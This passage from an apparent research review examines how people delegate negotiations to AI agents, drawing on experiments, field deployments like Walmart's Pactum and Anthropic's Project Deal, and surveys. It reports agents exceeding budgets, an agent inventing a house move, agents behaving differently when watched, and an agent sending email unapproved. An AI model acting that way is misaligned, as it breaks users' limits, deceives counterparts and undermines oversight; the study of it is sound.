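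Mell and colleagues studied deception using a questionnaire about tactics such as lying, withholding information and emotional manipulation. The answers can also be used as settings for an agent. In their first study, they told some people that their answers would programme an agent and asked others what they would do themselves. People with little negotiating experience were more willing to approve of deception when an agent would do it than when they would do it themselves. Experienced negotiators were comfortable with deception in both cases.

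In their second study, among people with the same level of experience, those who remembered their past negotiations as more negative were more willing to deceive. This is only a correlation, and deceiving others may well make negotiations more unpleasant.

The third study tested whether a bad experience changes people's instructions. Participants set up an agent to negotiate with another person on their behalf, for a chance to earn real money. Before it started, they bargained with what they thought was someone else's agent, and could then change their own agent's settings. The researchers had in fact designed these opponents and made some of them tough. One negotiation with a tough opponent made people much more willing to let their agents lie and manipulate emotions.

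Mell and colleagues suggest three reasons: people may learn tactics they did not know, want to retaliate, or conclude that negotiation is a dirty business. In each case, the new instructions may harm someone who did not provoke them. For example, a tenant who has just lost a flat to a hard-nosed letting agent might tell her AI agent to invent a rival offer when it negotiates with an honest landlord.

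Her instructions therefore depend on when she writes them. If she wants her agent to bargain as she would on a good day, she should probably not write its instructions right after a bad negotiation. A company that lets users adjust their agents after every deal could also unintentionally make the agents more deceptive over time.

### Would people delegate again?

The entrants in the tournament and the instruction writers in the car experiment had to use agents, so their results cannot show how many people would choose to. Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked people directly in the group experiment mentioned earlier, and most of those who had delegated said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. The experiment used a contribution game rather than a negotiation, so participants made no offers and had no agreement to accept or refuse.

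Each person in a group of six started with 40 units of experimental money. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose their remaining money. An equal share of the target was 20 units, but a player who paid less and relied on the others could keep more.

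Some groups played the game themselves. In other groups, each member picked one of five ready-made agents, which played all ten rounds without them. In a third set, members programmed their own agents, with rules such as paying 4 units whenever the others had paid less than a certain amount in the previous round. About 41% of these members chose rules of this kind, which make up for other players' low contributions. Only about 8% programmed an agent that never paid anything.

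Eight of the 12 groups that played directly reached the target, as did 13 of the 15 groups with ready-made agents and seven of the eight that programmed their own. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes the improvement as significant, but there were few groups. If delegation made no difference, the combined success rate of the groups that used agents would exceed that of the direct players by at least this much about one time in six.

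*Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), an earlier version of the study, suggests that distrust may have contributed to people's wish to play for themselves, in addition to the unequal payoffs. When other participants played in mixed groups of people and agents, many wrongly believed that the agents had contributed less than the people. The wish to play for themselves was also only a stated preference, since there was no next game.

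People may also have been right to want control. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with 460 people in groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of losing everything if it missed. Those who delegated programmed an agent, saw the result of a first game, and could then reprogram the agent for a second game they had not expected.

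People who delegated contributed in more rounds than people who played directly, but their groups were less precise in meeting the target. When players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units a round, delegating groups contributed an average of 91.8 units in the first game, about three more per person than they needed. In the second game they averaged 79.9, close enough to the target that some groups must have just missed it.

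Delegating groups did about as well as the others with those three amounts. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target in each game, and the delegating groups succeeded significantly less often. People playing for themselves could see how much was missing and adjust their payments, but an agent could only follow its rules, even if its owner had good intentions.

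People's wish to play directly may therefore have little to do with a control premium. Being able to change course during the game was useful, and they could reasonably want that ability back. A language model negotiating a lease can adapt to surprises far better than these simple agents, so a tenant may lose less by letting it negotiate for her, but it can adapt in ways that suit her only if it knows what she would want.

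### Agents that ignore their budgets

The agents described so far mostly followed their instructions fairly closely, but in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), some broke explicit rules. The researchers had language models buy and sell real products, including cars, electronic devices and property. They gave both agents the retail price, but only the seller's agent the wholesale cost. They told the buyer's agent to get the lowest price it could and never exceed its budget, and told the seller's agent never to sell below cost.

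The buyer had five different budgets for each product. For a phone that sells for $1,000 and costs the seller $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. With the lowest budget, no deal can satisfy both agents' instructions, so the right move for either agent is to walk away.

eLLMo reports that weaker models went over budget in more than 10% of negotiations, and that the weakest did so in about 18.5% of cases when budgets were tight. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but whose agent bought it for $900. Some agents paid more than the retail price, some sold at a loss, and others kept haggling without reaching an agreement.

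A separate program that checks prices against the budget, like those proposed for bounded delegation, could have blocked the $900 purchase, since that check takes no judgement. The risk of overspending is therefore a good reason to use such a program alongside written instructions, but not to have the user approve every offer.

Another problem, which is harder to block, is that the size of the budget seems to have influenced how hard buyers' agents bargained. Agents with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they too had instructions to get the lowest price. If the tenant tells her agent that she can go up to $1,550, it may treat that as permission to spend the full amount.

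She could tell the agent that her limit is $1,500. But then the agent would turn down a rent of $1,520 on her preferred terms, which would have given her a surplus of $30 a month. A better solution might be to give the agent a target and put the real limit only in the program that checks its offers. The agent would then not have the limit to reveal to the landlord's agent, although it could start to infer it if the program kept blocking its offers.

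### When one side has the better agent

The experiment also showed how much a deal can depend on which model each side uses. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, each as both buyer and seller. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall and GPT-3.5 the weakest. When selling, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but closed few deals, so it earned less in total.

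The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than in an even match, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

Two per cent of a $1,520 rent is just over $30 a month, enough to wipe out the tenant's whole surplus. She might never notice, because the agent would still have got her a rent below the advertised one.

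This seems to contradict the car experiment, in which better models made little difference, but eLLMo reports that all the agents in that experiment ran on the same model. When two sides are dividing a fixed sum and both get better agents, the improvements may largely cancel out. The tenant gains from a better agent mainly when the landlord does not have one.

These results are from 2025, and companies have long since replaced the models tested. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said in June 2025 that consumers should perhaps use AI shopping agents only to search for information. Pei would not have let one negotiate a car purchase. That was sensible advice for those models, but their rate of overspending is a poor guide to how often current models overspend.

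Differences between agents persisted in at least one newer generation of models. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* describes a comparison in which some Anthropic employees had agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and others had agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $3.64 more on average and paid $2.45 less as buyers, which are sizeable amounts in a market where the median price was $12. These price differences measure how well the agents bargained, not how reliably they followed their instructions.

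Trying out an agent before letting it bargain alone may not be enough either. In *Agentic Interactions*, people could practice as much as they liked, and their results still differed widely. An agent may also behave differently when its user is watching, the subject of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). If it does, a tenant who supervises a few trial negotiations could misjudge how her agent will treat the landlord, or handle her money, once it bargains alone.

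## Observing people who use working agents

In the car experiment and the tournament, the goods were imaginary and nobody had to live with the deal. Agents at work spend real money and change real contracts, and their users may deal with them day after day. Observing these users can show, for example, whether people stop reading what they approve, which one laboratory session cannot. But the users have usually volunteered, or an employer has chosen the agent for them, so observation reveals little about people who would have refused to use one.

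### Colleagues who let Claude trade for them

Project Deal, in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them, came close to everyday haggling. Each employee had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent. In an interview beforehand, employees could describe how their agent should behave. After that, they could only watch some of the trading in the company's chat system.

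Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. Only one run counted, and employees learned which one after answering a survey about all four. In two runs, every agent used the larger model, Opus. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller model, Haiku. Anthropic could therefore compare what people thought of their agents with how well the agents did.

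Most of the volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, though none of them had to pay. Of the 69 volunteers, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it, so the 46% represents between 24 and 28 people. Anthropic did not offer a version in which users approved each deal, so these answers do not show that the volunteers preferred an agent without an approval step.

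The average fairness rating of about 4 does not by itself show that individual deals were fair. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so a market that was unfair to buyers as often as to sellers could also average 4.

People were also poor judges of their own agents. Opus closed about two more deals per person than Haiku and got better prices. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. But of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, only 17 preferred the trades Opus had made. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if the model made no difference to people's rankings. With so few people, Anthropic could have missed a moderate preference for Opus, but the difference was not obvious to the employees. Satisfaction with an agent that acts alone is therefore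 weak evidence that it served its user well, and people with a poor agent may see no reason to ask for more control.

Employees used the little influence they had. One wanted his agent to be nice because the buyers were coworkers. Another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and a third asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy, which it did. But aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set asking prices about $26 higher. Setting the price gave sellers more instrumental control than choosing the tone, though choosing the tone may have done more for their sense of control, which Anthropic did not measure.

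If users had approved each finished deal, they would have caught the duplicate snowboard, but not false statements made during the negotiation. One agent offered a free day with its user's dog, and in the long exchange that followed, an agent blamed a slow reply on a house move that had never happened. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The two employees and the dog met as arranged. A tenant could likewise sign a good lease without learning that her agent had invented a reason for her move.

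Anthropic describes its volunteers as having a "possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI play an influential role in their lives. They also worked for the company that makes the agents, and they were trading unwanted belongings with colleagues they could talk to if a deal went wrong. Their experience shows that some people are content with full delegation when little is at stake, but not how common such people are or whether the same volunteers would let an agent make a higher-stakes commitment, such as signing a lease.

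### What a short interview misses

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly how accurately an agent represents the preferences of the person it acts for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After chatting for about five minutes about what they liked to read, each sent an agent to trade for another book. The employees also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

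Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the result is much closer to guessing than to full agreement. The company found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded. Asking users a question at the right moment might have helped, just as asking the tenant about the second year of her lease was worth $15 a month on average.

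Some agents also gave up part of what their users wanted for the sake of others. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, agents told to be tough did slightly better, while more cooperative agents deliberately took books lower on their users' lists so that every agent could get one. Colleagues swapping summer reading may well have approved of this, but the tenant would object if her agent let another applicant have the flat, and she might never find out why she lost it.

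### Walmart and its smaller suppliers

Walmart was already using a negotiation agent on real contracts in 2021. The agent bargains with suppliers by chat and was made by Pactum, which sells automated negotiation to large businesses. Walmart planned to try it first on suppliers of low-volume, niche products, according to Chain Store Age. Such agents appeal to large companies because many of their contracts are too small to justify a negotiator's time but add up to a great deal of money, according to Fortune (2021).

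The principal here is a company, Walmart, which exercised much of its control before the bargaining began. Pactum's analysts worked out what Walmart valued in each set of negotiations. Walmart managers responsible for budgets and supplier relationships helped write the scenarios, and its buyers drew up a list of suppliers, according to *Understanding Walmart's Automated Supplier Negotiations*, an unsigned article that appears to be a copy of one from Forbes. When a negotiation ended, the software updated Walmart's systems automatically, but that alone does not show whether a buyer first had to approve the deal.

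The same article reports that Walmart reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers in the pilot, above its target of 20%. On average, negotiations took 11 days, and Walmart saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms to 35 days.

Pactum's own figures are more favorable. Its co-founder Martin Rand told Fortune that a customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's claim that Walmart saved 3% on average and could negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once. Pactum sells the software, so it has good reason to choose its best numbers. Savings and profitability are also different measures, so the higher figures do not show that the agent improved after the pilot.

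Fox Business also cites a report that about 75% of the suppliers preferred negotiating with the chatbot to negotiating with a person. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, in which people offered less to opponents they believed to be AI. People can like an opponent without giving it good terms, and these suppliers were dealing with a very large customer.

The suppliers' preference also depends on what a human negotiator would have offered them. Companies never negotiate with most of their suppliers because their staff lack the time, according to an interview in Procurement Magazine (2026) that presents Pactum's view. A small supplier may have been comparing the chatbot with a buyer who rarely replied. The suppliers also made their own offers to someone else's agent instead of delegating to one, so their answers show how people feel about bargaining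 against software but not whether they would let software bargain for them.

A large company also takes less risk than a tenant when it gives up control over single deals. Suppose the agent's result on any one contract is typically 10% better or worse than Walmart expected. If Walmart has 2,000 such contracts of equal size and the errors are independent, its average result will typically be off by about 0.2% (10% divided by the square root of 2,000). A tenant with one lease would typically be off by the full 10%.

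The errors will not be independent if the scenario contains a mistake. An agent that undervalues prompt delivery would do so in all 2,000 negotiations, and the savings would look good until deliveries started to arrive late. Approving the rules and checking a sample of the results may therefore protect more money for Walmart than approving every deal, though the tenant gets no such benefit from reviewing a sample.

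Procurement Magazine reported in July 2026 that Walmart now uses Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. In the interview, Pactum describes agents that work within defined rules and keep full records, but even Pactum accepts that strategic suppliers and major contracts still require human judgment. The need for human judgment thus depends on the value of the contract and the importance of the relationship. Most tenants would consider their own lease a major contract by either measure.

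### Too many requests to read

The students in Yu's insurance experiment had one deal to approve, but people who use phones and websites get repeated requests for access to their data, and many start accepting them without reading. Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022) call this consent fatigue in *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*. Users also come to feel that they have lost control of their data, even though they still approve each request, so giving people more decisions can make them feel less in control.

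But people do not always avoid the effort. Filipczuk and colleagues cite a study in which participants could erase their data from every optional field of a form at once. Most instead went through the questions one by one and decided what to share. Some enjoyed sharing information about themselves, while others hoped for something in return. The two findings are compatible because one form takes much less effort than a daily series of requests.

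To reduce that burden, the researchers built an agent that negotiates permissions with a service provider. Participants installed the experimental tool on their own phones and bargained over their real private data. One side could propose part of an agreement and leave the other to complete it. For example, a user's agent might specify which data she would share and let the provider fill in what it would give in return. The agent then showed the user a proposed agreement, which she could accept or override to continue negotiating, whereas Yu's students could only take their policy or go without.

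The researchers compared this arrangement with the usual one, in which users must grant every permission a service requests or give up the service. When participants could negotiate, they shared data more than 2.5 times as often but regretted the same percentage of their decisions to share. The results also suggested that negotiating could take less mental effort.

People who grant more permissions but regret the same percentage of them still regret more in total. Someone who grants ten permissions and regrets two would, at the same rate, regret five if she granted 25. Whether she is better off depends on how much she benefits from the other 20. The service provider gains from the extra sharing either way, so a higher number of agreements doesn't prove that the agent served its user.

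It is also unclear how much of the change came from automation. Participants who negotiated could share some data and withhold the rest, which the take-it-or-leave-it group could not do. A list of switches might have had some of the same effect without any agent. To isolate the agent's contribution, researchers would have to compare the agent with a version in which people had the same options but did all the bargaining themselves.

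The agent learned people's preferences from whether they accepted or overrode its proposals. One version learned from each user individually. Another started by placing the user in one of three privacy types, based on a short questionnaire about attitudes to privacy, and adjusted the type as the user made decisions. The version with types was more accurate overall, but the individual version improved over eight rounds of negotiation and was more accurate by the end.

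An agent of this kind could ask often at first and less often later, but it would need the early answers to be genuine. If a tired user accepts a proposal without reading it, the agent will treat her acceptance as evidence that she likes the terms and will propose similar ones next time. Fatigue could therefore harm future deals as well as the present one. The tenant has a different problem. She rents a flat only every few years, so her agent would have very few decisions to learn from.

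Agents that switch households between energy tariffs are less similar to negotiation agents. Alan and colleagues ran field trials that compared manual, semi-automatic and automatic switching. Their agents chose tariffs without bargaining, so no opponent had to wait while a household decided whether to approve a switch. People who find semi-automatic switching convenient may therefore still find semi-automatic negotiation too slow.

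### An email nobody had checked

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 students a general-purpose agent and found that sending a message was the action the students most wanted to approve. The task was not a negotiation, but bargaining agents mostly act by sending messages to other people, and the tenant's agent would have to send one every time it made an offer.

The students were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech and received $20 for a session of about 45 minutes. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, the agent in the study, or anything comparable. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. In the version the researchers used, it sent emails and saved files without showing them to the user first.

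Each student used the agent for five tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

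The wish for approval was significantly stronger for the email than for any other task. In their written comments, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought that a person should review it first, explaining, "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." People may not know what they want to say until they see a draft, so instructions given in advance can only partly replace approval.

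Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which they define as regret that an agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even though it did the work well. A milder form also appeared with the schedule, when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they had not asked for.

The evidence that students felt regret even when the work had no fault is weaker than the name suggests. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some students may have wanted to approve it first because it was not very good. The researchers also inferred regret from written comments instead of measuring it on a scale. After each task, they asked what was most confusing or risky about it, which invites people to look for something to worry about.

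The researchers conclude that irreversible actions that other people could see bothered students more than high stakes alone. Students had little wish to approve the assignment check, which had the highest stakes in the study. But the agent only identified the right file and never submitted it, so students could still check its answer before acting on it. The researchers did not test a high-stakes action that reached another person, such as accepting a lease. They acknowledge that the email differed from the assignment check in several ways and that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

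All the students also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. Part of their reaction may have been shock at first seeing the agent act on its own, which might fade with practice. A study that followed users for several months could show whether they come to accept the agent sending emails they haven't seen or turn it off.

The stakes were also low because the documents were invented and the email came from a test account. Pochampally and colleagues argue that students would have objected more strongly if a real professor had been about to read the message. That is likely for a first email, but over many emails real use could have the opposite effect, since people with work to do may tire of previews that a paid participant is happy to read.

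Most of the students were willing to use an agent. Afterwards, they agreed that they preferred to approve important actions (an average of 4.60 out of 5) and that they would use the agent in future with the right safeguards (4.45). Seven of the 20 would have used it for many everyday tasks, and nine only for low-risk personal tasks. Self-selection affected these ratings less than those in Project Deal, because the researchers deliberately picked people with different views on how much control to keep. However, all the students studied computing, and the researchers expect less technical users to be more cautious.

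### Which moves to approve

Pochampally and colleagues propose that users set permissions by type of action. An agent might always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about saving files and remember the answer. This works well when most of the agent's actions stay on the user's computer. In a negotiation, nearly every move reaches the other side and is hard to take back, so under the same rule the tenant would have to approve almost everything, like the phone user with too many requests.

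Suppose her agent drafts 40 messages to landlords in a week, and she has the patience to read only ten carefully. One draft contains a serious mistake. If she reads ten at random, she has a 25% chance of catching it. If the agent instead asks her to review only the ten drafts that make or accept an offer, she will catch any mistake in those, but she will miss it if the agent reveals her limit in a message about the heating. Asking her to review fewer drafts therefore helps only if they include the ones that could do the most damage.

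Anthropic has been considering how often a negotiating agent should check back with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent, according to Financial Times sources cited by 凤凰网. The company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This resembles the rules Walmart's managers set in advance. The document could settle who is responsible for a deal and spare the user some interruptions, but it would only cover situations the user had thought of before signing.

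The tenant could combine the two by letting her agent answer routine questions under a signed mandate and making every offer herself. The agent would then have to recognise when it was about to make an offer. If the landlord asks when she could move in and the agent replies that 1 September would be fine, it has answered a routine question but also made a concession worth $50 a month.

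## Surveys of how much autonomy people say they would allow

Studies of working agents leave out most of the people who would never use one. Surveys can include those people and cover many tasks with each respondent in half an hour. But most respondents are judging agents they have not used, and they don't have to live with their answers. For example, a tenant who says she would want to approve every message to her landlord doesn't then have to read any messages.

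The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded, which explains much of the apparently wide disagreement among surveys from 2025 and 2026 about how much control people want.

### How much of the task?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey briefly described 45 everyday tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person judged nine tasks, one picked at random from each area, giving 2,601 judgements.

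The main question was, supposing an AI system could do the task completely, "how much of the task would you want it to do?" People chose "none" in 16.0% of cases, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and "the entire amount" in 15.0%. The average is just over 2 on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Area of life | Average score, from 0 to 4 | One of the five tasks |
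|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Tracking a budget |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Keeping track of medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting a story or article |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Writing a journal |

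People disagreed sharply in some areas, which the averages don't show. Personal finance is near the middle of the table, but 18.7% of the answers there were "none", the second-highest share of any area, and 17.0% were "the entire amount", the third-highest. People who agree that money is very important may still disagree about who should manage it.

The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI. More than half used language models at least once a day, and 61.9% had a positive or very positive attitude to AI. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share of the general public who would want no automation is therefore probably higher than 16.0%.

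### What goes with wanting more automation

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would trust different workers with each task. AI agents averaged 3.02, human workers 3.41, and human-AI teams 3.43. As in Kaiser and colleagues' survey, the human was someone other than the participant, so the ratings do not show whether people trusted an AI less than they trusted themselves.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each of several factors was associated with wanting automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the AI agent had by far the strongest association, with a coefficient of 0.473. Among people who answered everything else the same way, those who trusted the agent "a lot" would score about 0.95 points higher on wanting automation, on average, than those who trusted it "a little", which is two points lower on the trust scale. That difference is nearly one step on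 the automation scale, such as from "a moderate amount" to "a lot".

People also wanted more automation if they would let the AI take the lead in a team (coefficient 0.200), had already used AI for the task (0.164) or expected it to save them money (0.074). They wanted less automation if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (−0.077). This worry was the survey's closest measure of how much people value doing something themselves, and its coefficient is small compared with the one for trust.

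The main question included an instruction to assume that the AI could do the whole task, which should have removed doubts about its skill. Answers were still strongly linked to trust, which suggests that many people doubted its skill anyway, or doubted something else, such as whose interests the agent would serve. A low automation score therefore does not measure the control premium.

These figures are associations, because nobody varied how much people trusted the agent. An easy task could raise both scores. For example, someone may trust an AI to write a packing list, and want it to, because little can go wrong. The automation answers could also have influenced the trust answers. Every participant answered the automation question first, so a person who had just said that the AI should do everything may have reported high trust to be consistent. The coefficient also combines differences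 in how much people trust AI in general with differences in how much the same person trusts it for different tasks. To find out whether trust itself makes people delegate, researchers would have to change it for some people and not others.

The same caution applies to factors that seemed not to matter. Worry about privacy had a coefficient of 0.003, effectively zero, but that estimate compares people with equal trust in the agent. If a tenant's worry about her data makes her trust an agent less, and lower trust makes her keep the task herself, then privacy does affect her decision, and holding trust constant hides the effect.

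### The tasks closest to bargaining

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* opens with an imaginary user, Maya, who approves an agent's reply to her landlord with a tap but hesitates when it offers to negotiate a pay adjustment with her manager. None of the survey's 45 tasks involves bargaining, so the survey does not test that hesitation.

Three tasks come fairly close to negotiation. "HR Communication" includes drafting a request for a pay adjustment, though not arguing for it afterwards. "Customer Service Support" involves contacting a company about questions, problems or account issues, and some of those conversations would turn into negotiating a refund. "Subscription Management" covers cancellations and renewals, which is when many companies offer a discount.

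These tasks belong to different areas of life, and the average was 1.96 for the workplace and 2.37 for communication. The researchers did not compare single tasks on the main question because each had fewer than 60 answers and the tasks differed in too many ways. So the survey cannot place bargaining on its scale, even roughly.

Appointment scheduling also resembles negotiation, since the agent has to reach an agreement with another party. Among people who described how they would like an AI to do it, 76.8% wanted it to carry out the task or produce the result itself. One respondent wanted the agent to find and coordinate times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which delegates the whole task but keeps a veto. Unlike in a lease negotiation, however, the two sides in scheduling rarely want opposite things, and a bad result is easy to change.

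### Asking for oversight and agreeing to it

After the main question, everyone who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. A researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers by what people requested. People asked for help or suggestions in 66.2% of the answers and asked the AI to do the work itself in 48.0%. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8%.

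In a 2026 poll of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, 77% preferred human approval before an AI agent acts, according to Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*. Sumsub paid Blackbox, a market research company, to run the poll. Sumsub sells identity checks, including a service that verifies AI agents, so it gains if businesses believe that consumers want safeguards.

The two figures can't be compared directly because the 77% is a share of people, while the 8.8% is a share of answers, and each person could give up to nine. The 8.8% comes to about 190 answers asking for oversight. The share of the 289 participants who asked for it at least once could be anywhere from 8%, if the same few people gave all of those answers, to about two thirds, if each answer came from a different person.

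People also had to think of oversight themselves in the first survey, whereas the pollsters raised it in the second. People often don't mention a requirement they take for granted, but agree with it when asked. And many of those who asked only for suggestions had no need to mention approval, because they would still take the final step themselves.

The tasks differed too. Someone who wants a recipe has little to approve, while the poll was about agents that take actions, including with people's money. Finally, people who wanted no automation never saw the question about how the AI should work, and they might have been the most likely to insist on approval.

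It is unclear exactly what the 77% measures. Blackbox reports it as a preference for approval. Sumsub's *Four in Ten Greater China Consumers Report Negative Experiences* (2026) reports it as the share who would "feel more secure" if agents needed approval, especially for payments, sensitive data or irreversible actions. Sumsub's *Building Trust as AI Agents Take Hold* (2026) describes people who want to review and approve actions beforehand, at 73% in mainland China and 78% in Hong Kong. These are three different attitudes. For example, a tenant might well feel more secure if her agent had to ask before every message, but still decide that the security isn't worth the interruptions.

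Other answers in the same poll also suggest that many people like the idea of approval in general but would not want to give it every time. Only 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction by hand, although approval matters most for payments. Among people who called themselves early adopters, 59% trusted agents to work without human review. In mainland China, 37% of respondents said they had already let AI take real actions for them.

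Blackbox suggests that people want to approve an agent's decisions as a kind of insurance. Only 39% of respondents trusted existing rules to protect them if an agent made a mistake, and respondents disagreed about who should be responsible for a financial error. If so, a guarantee against losses could make some people give up their approval step, while those who simply like to decide would keep it.

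Respondents to Wheeler and colleagues' main question had no way to say "do it all, but let me approve the result". A tenant who wants an agent to contact landlords, haggle and bring back a finished lease for her signature could reasonably choose "the entire amount" or "a lot". The 15.0% who chose "the entire amount" may therefore include people who would never let an agent sign. The researchers recognise the problem and recommend asking separately about how much work the AI does, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has final authority.

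*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) reports a survey of 126 people about how much autonomy they would allow agents in cars, with approval as one of the options. For most functions, the average answer fell between level 1 and level 2, in the range where the car suggests an action or needs approval to carry it out. Overtaking the vehicle ahead averaged 1.48. But the answers varied too much for any single level to be a clear favourite, and driving has dangers that bargaining lacks.

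### What workers want and what they think a task needs

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much they would want an AI to do particular tasks from their own jobs, if it could do the whole task. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their jobs, then answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

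For 46.1% of the 844 tasks, the average answer was above 3, which the researchers count as a positive attitude to automation. But 3 means "moderately", so workers who chose it also wanted a fair amount of automation. Only 6.16% of tasks averaged 2 ("slightly") or less. These answers could support either the claim that workers are lukewarm about automating most of their tasks or the claim that they reject it for very few.

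The survey also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a task depends on the person. At H1, the agent does everything alone. At H3, person and agent are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H5, the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. H3 was workers' most common choice in 45.2% of occupations, and the researchers conclude that many workers want an equal partnership with AI.

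The workers said how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but a person can think that a task needs her without wanting to be involved. The tenant, for example, may believe that no agent could get her a good lease without constant help and wish that one could. The middle option was "moderate collaboration needed", a natural choice for workers who were unsure. Describing that choice as a wish for equal partnership overstates what they said.

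Wheeler and colleagues adapted this question for their own survey, where it also asked what completing the task successfully would require. That may be why the answers were almost unrelated to how much automation people wanted. In both surveys, people saw a role for themselves in most tasks, but the results are weaker evidence that they want to keep that role.

AI experts rated the same work tasks, and Wheeler and colleagues report that workers wanted more human agency than the experts thought technically necessary in nearly half of them. The experts were judging the agents of early 2025, so the gap has probably grown unless workers' preferences have also changed. The overall results do not separate negotiation from other work.

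### Polls about shopping

Most consumer polls about agents concern buying rather than bargaining, and someone could easily permit one and forbid the other. A shopper who lets an agent buy detergent at the listed price gives up the choice of product. One who lets it haggle also gives up control of what it says to the seller, but she can still refuse the deal if she keeps a veto.

*Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the 2026 polls, Accenture's survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries. Accenture advises companies on preparing for AI agents, so it benefits if those companies expect their customers to use agents. Gartner (2026), which sells advice to marketing departments, among others, surveyed 322 US consumers and drew a more cautious conclusion. *Many Consumers Say 'No Thanks' to Agent-Based Payments* (Digital Transactions, 2026) reports a survey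 of 2,000 people in the United States and Britain by Riskified, which sells fraud protection to online shops.

| Who paid for the poll | A limited role for AI | A larger role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | 74% would have an agent carry out specific tasks | 32% would let it choose a purchase and then approve it; 9% would let it buy alone |
| Gartner | 31% would let AI narrow down a choice of household supplies | At most 11% would let it make the decision, even for everyday goods |
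| Riskified | 61.5% had used AI to find products or get recommendations | 55% were not comfortable with agents buying for them |

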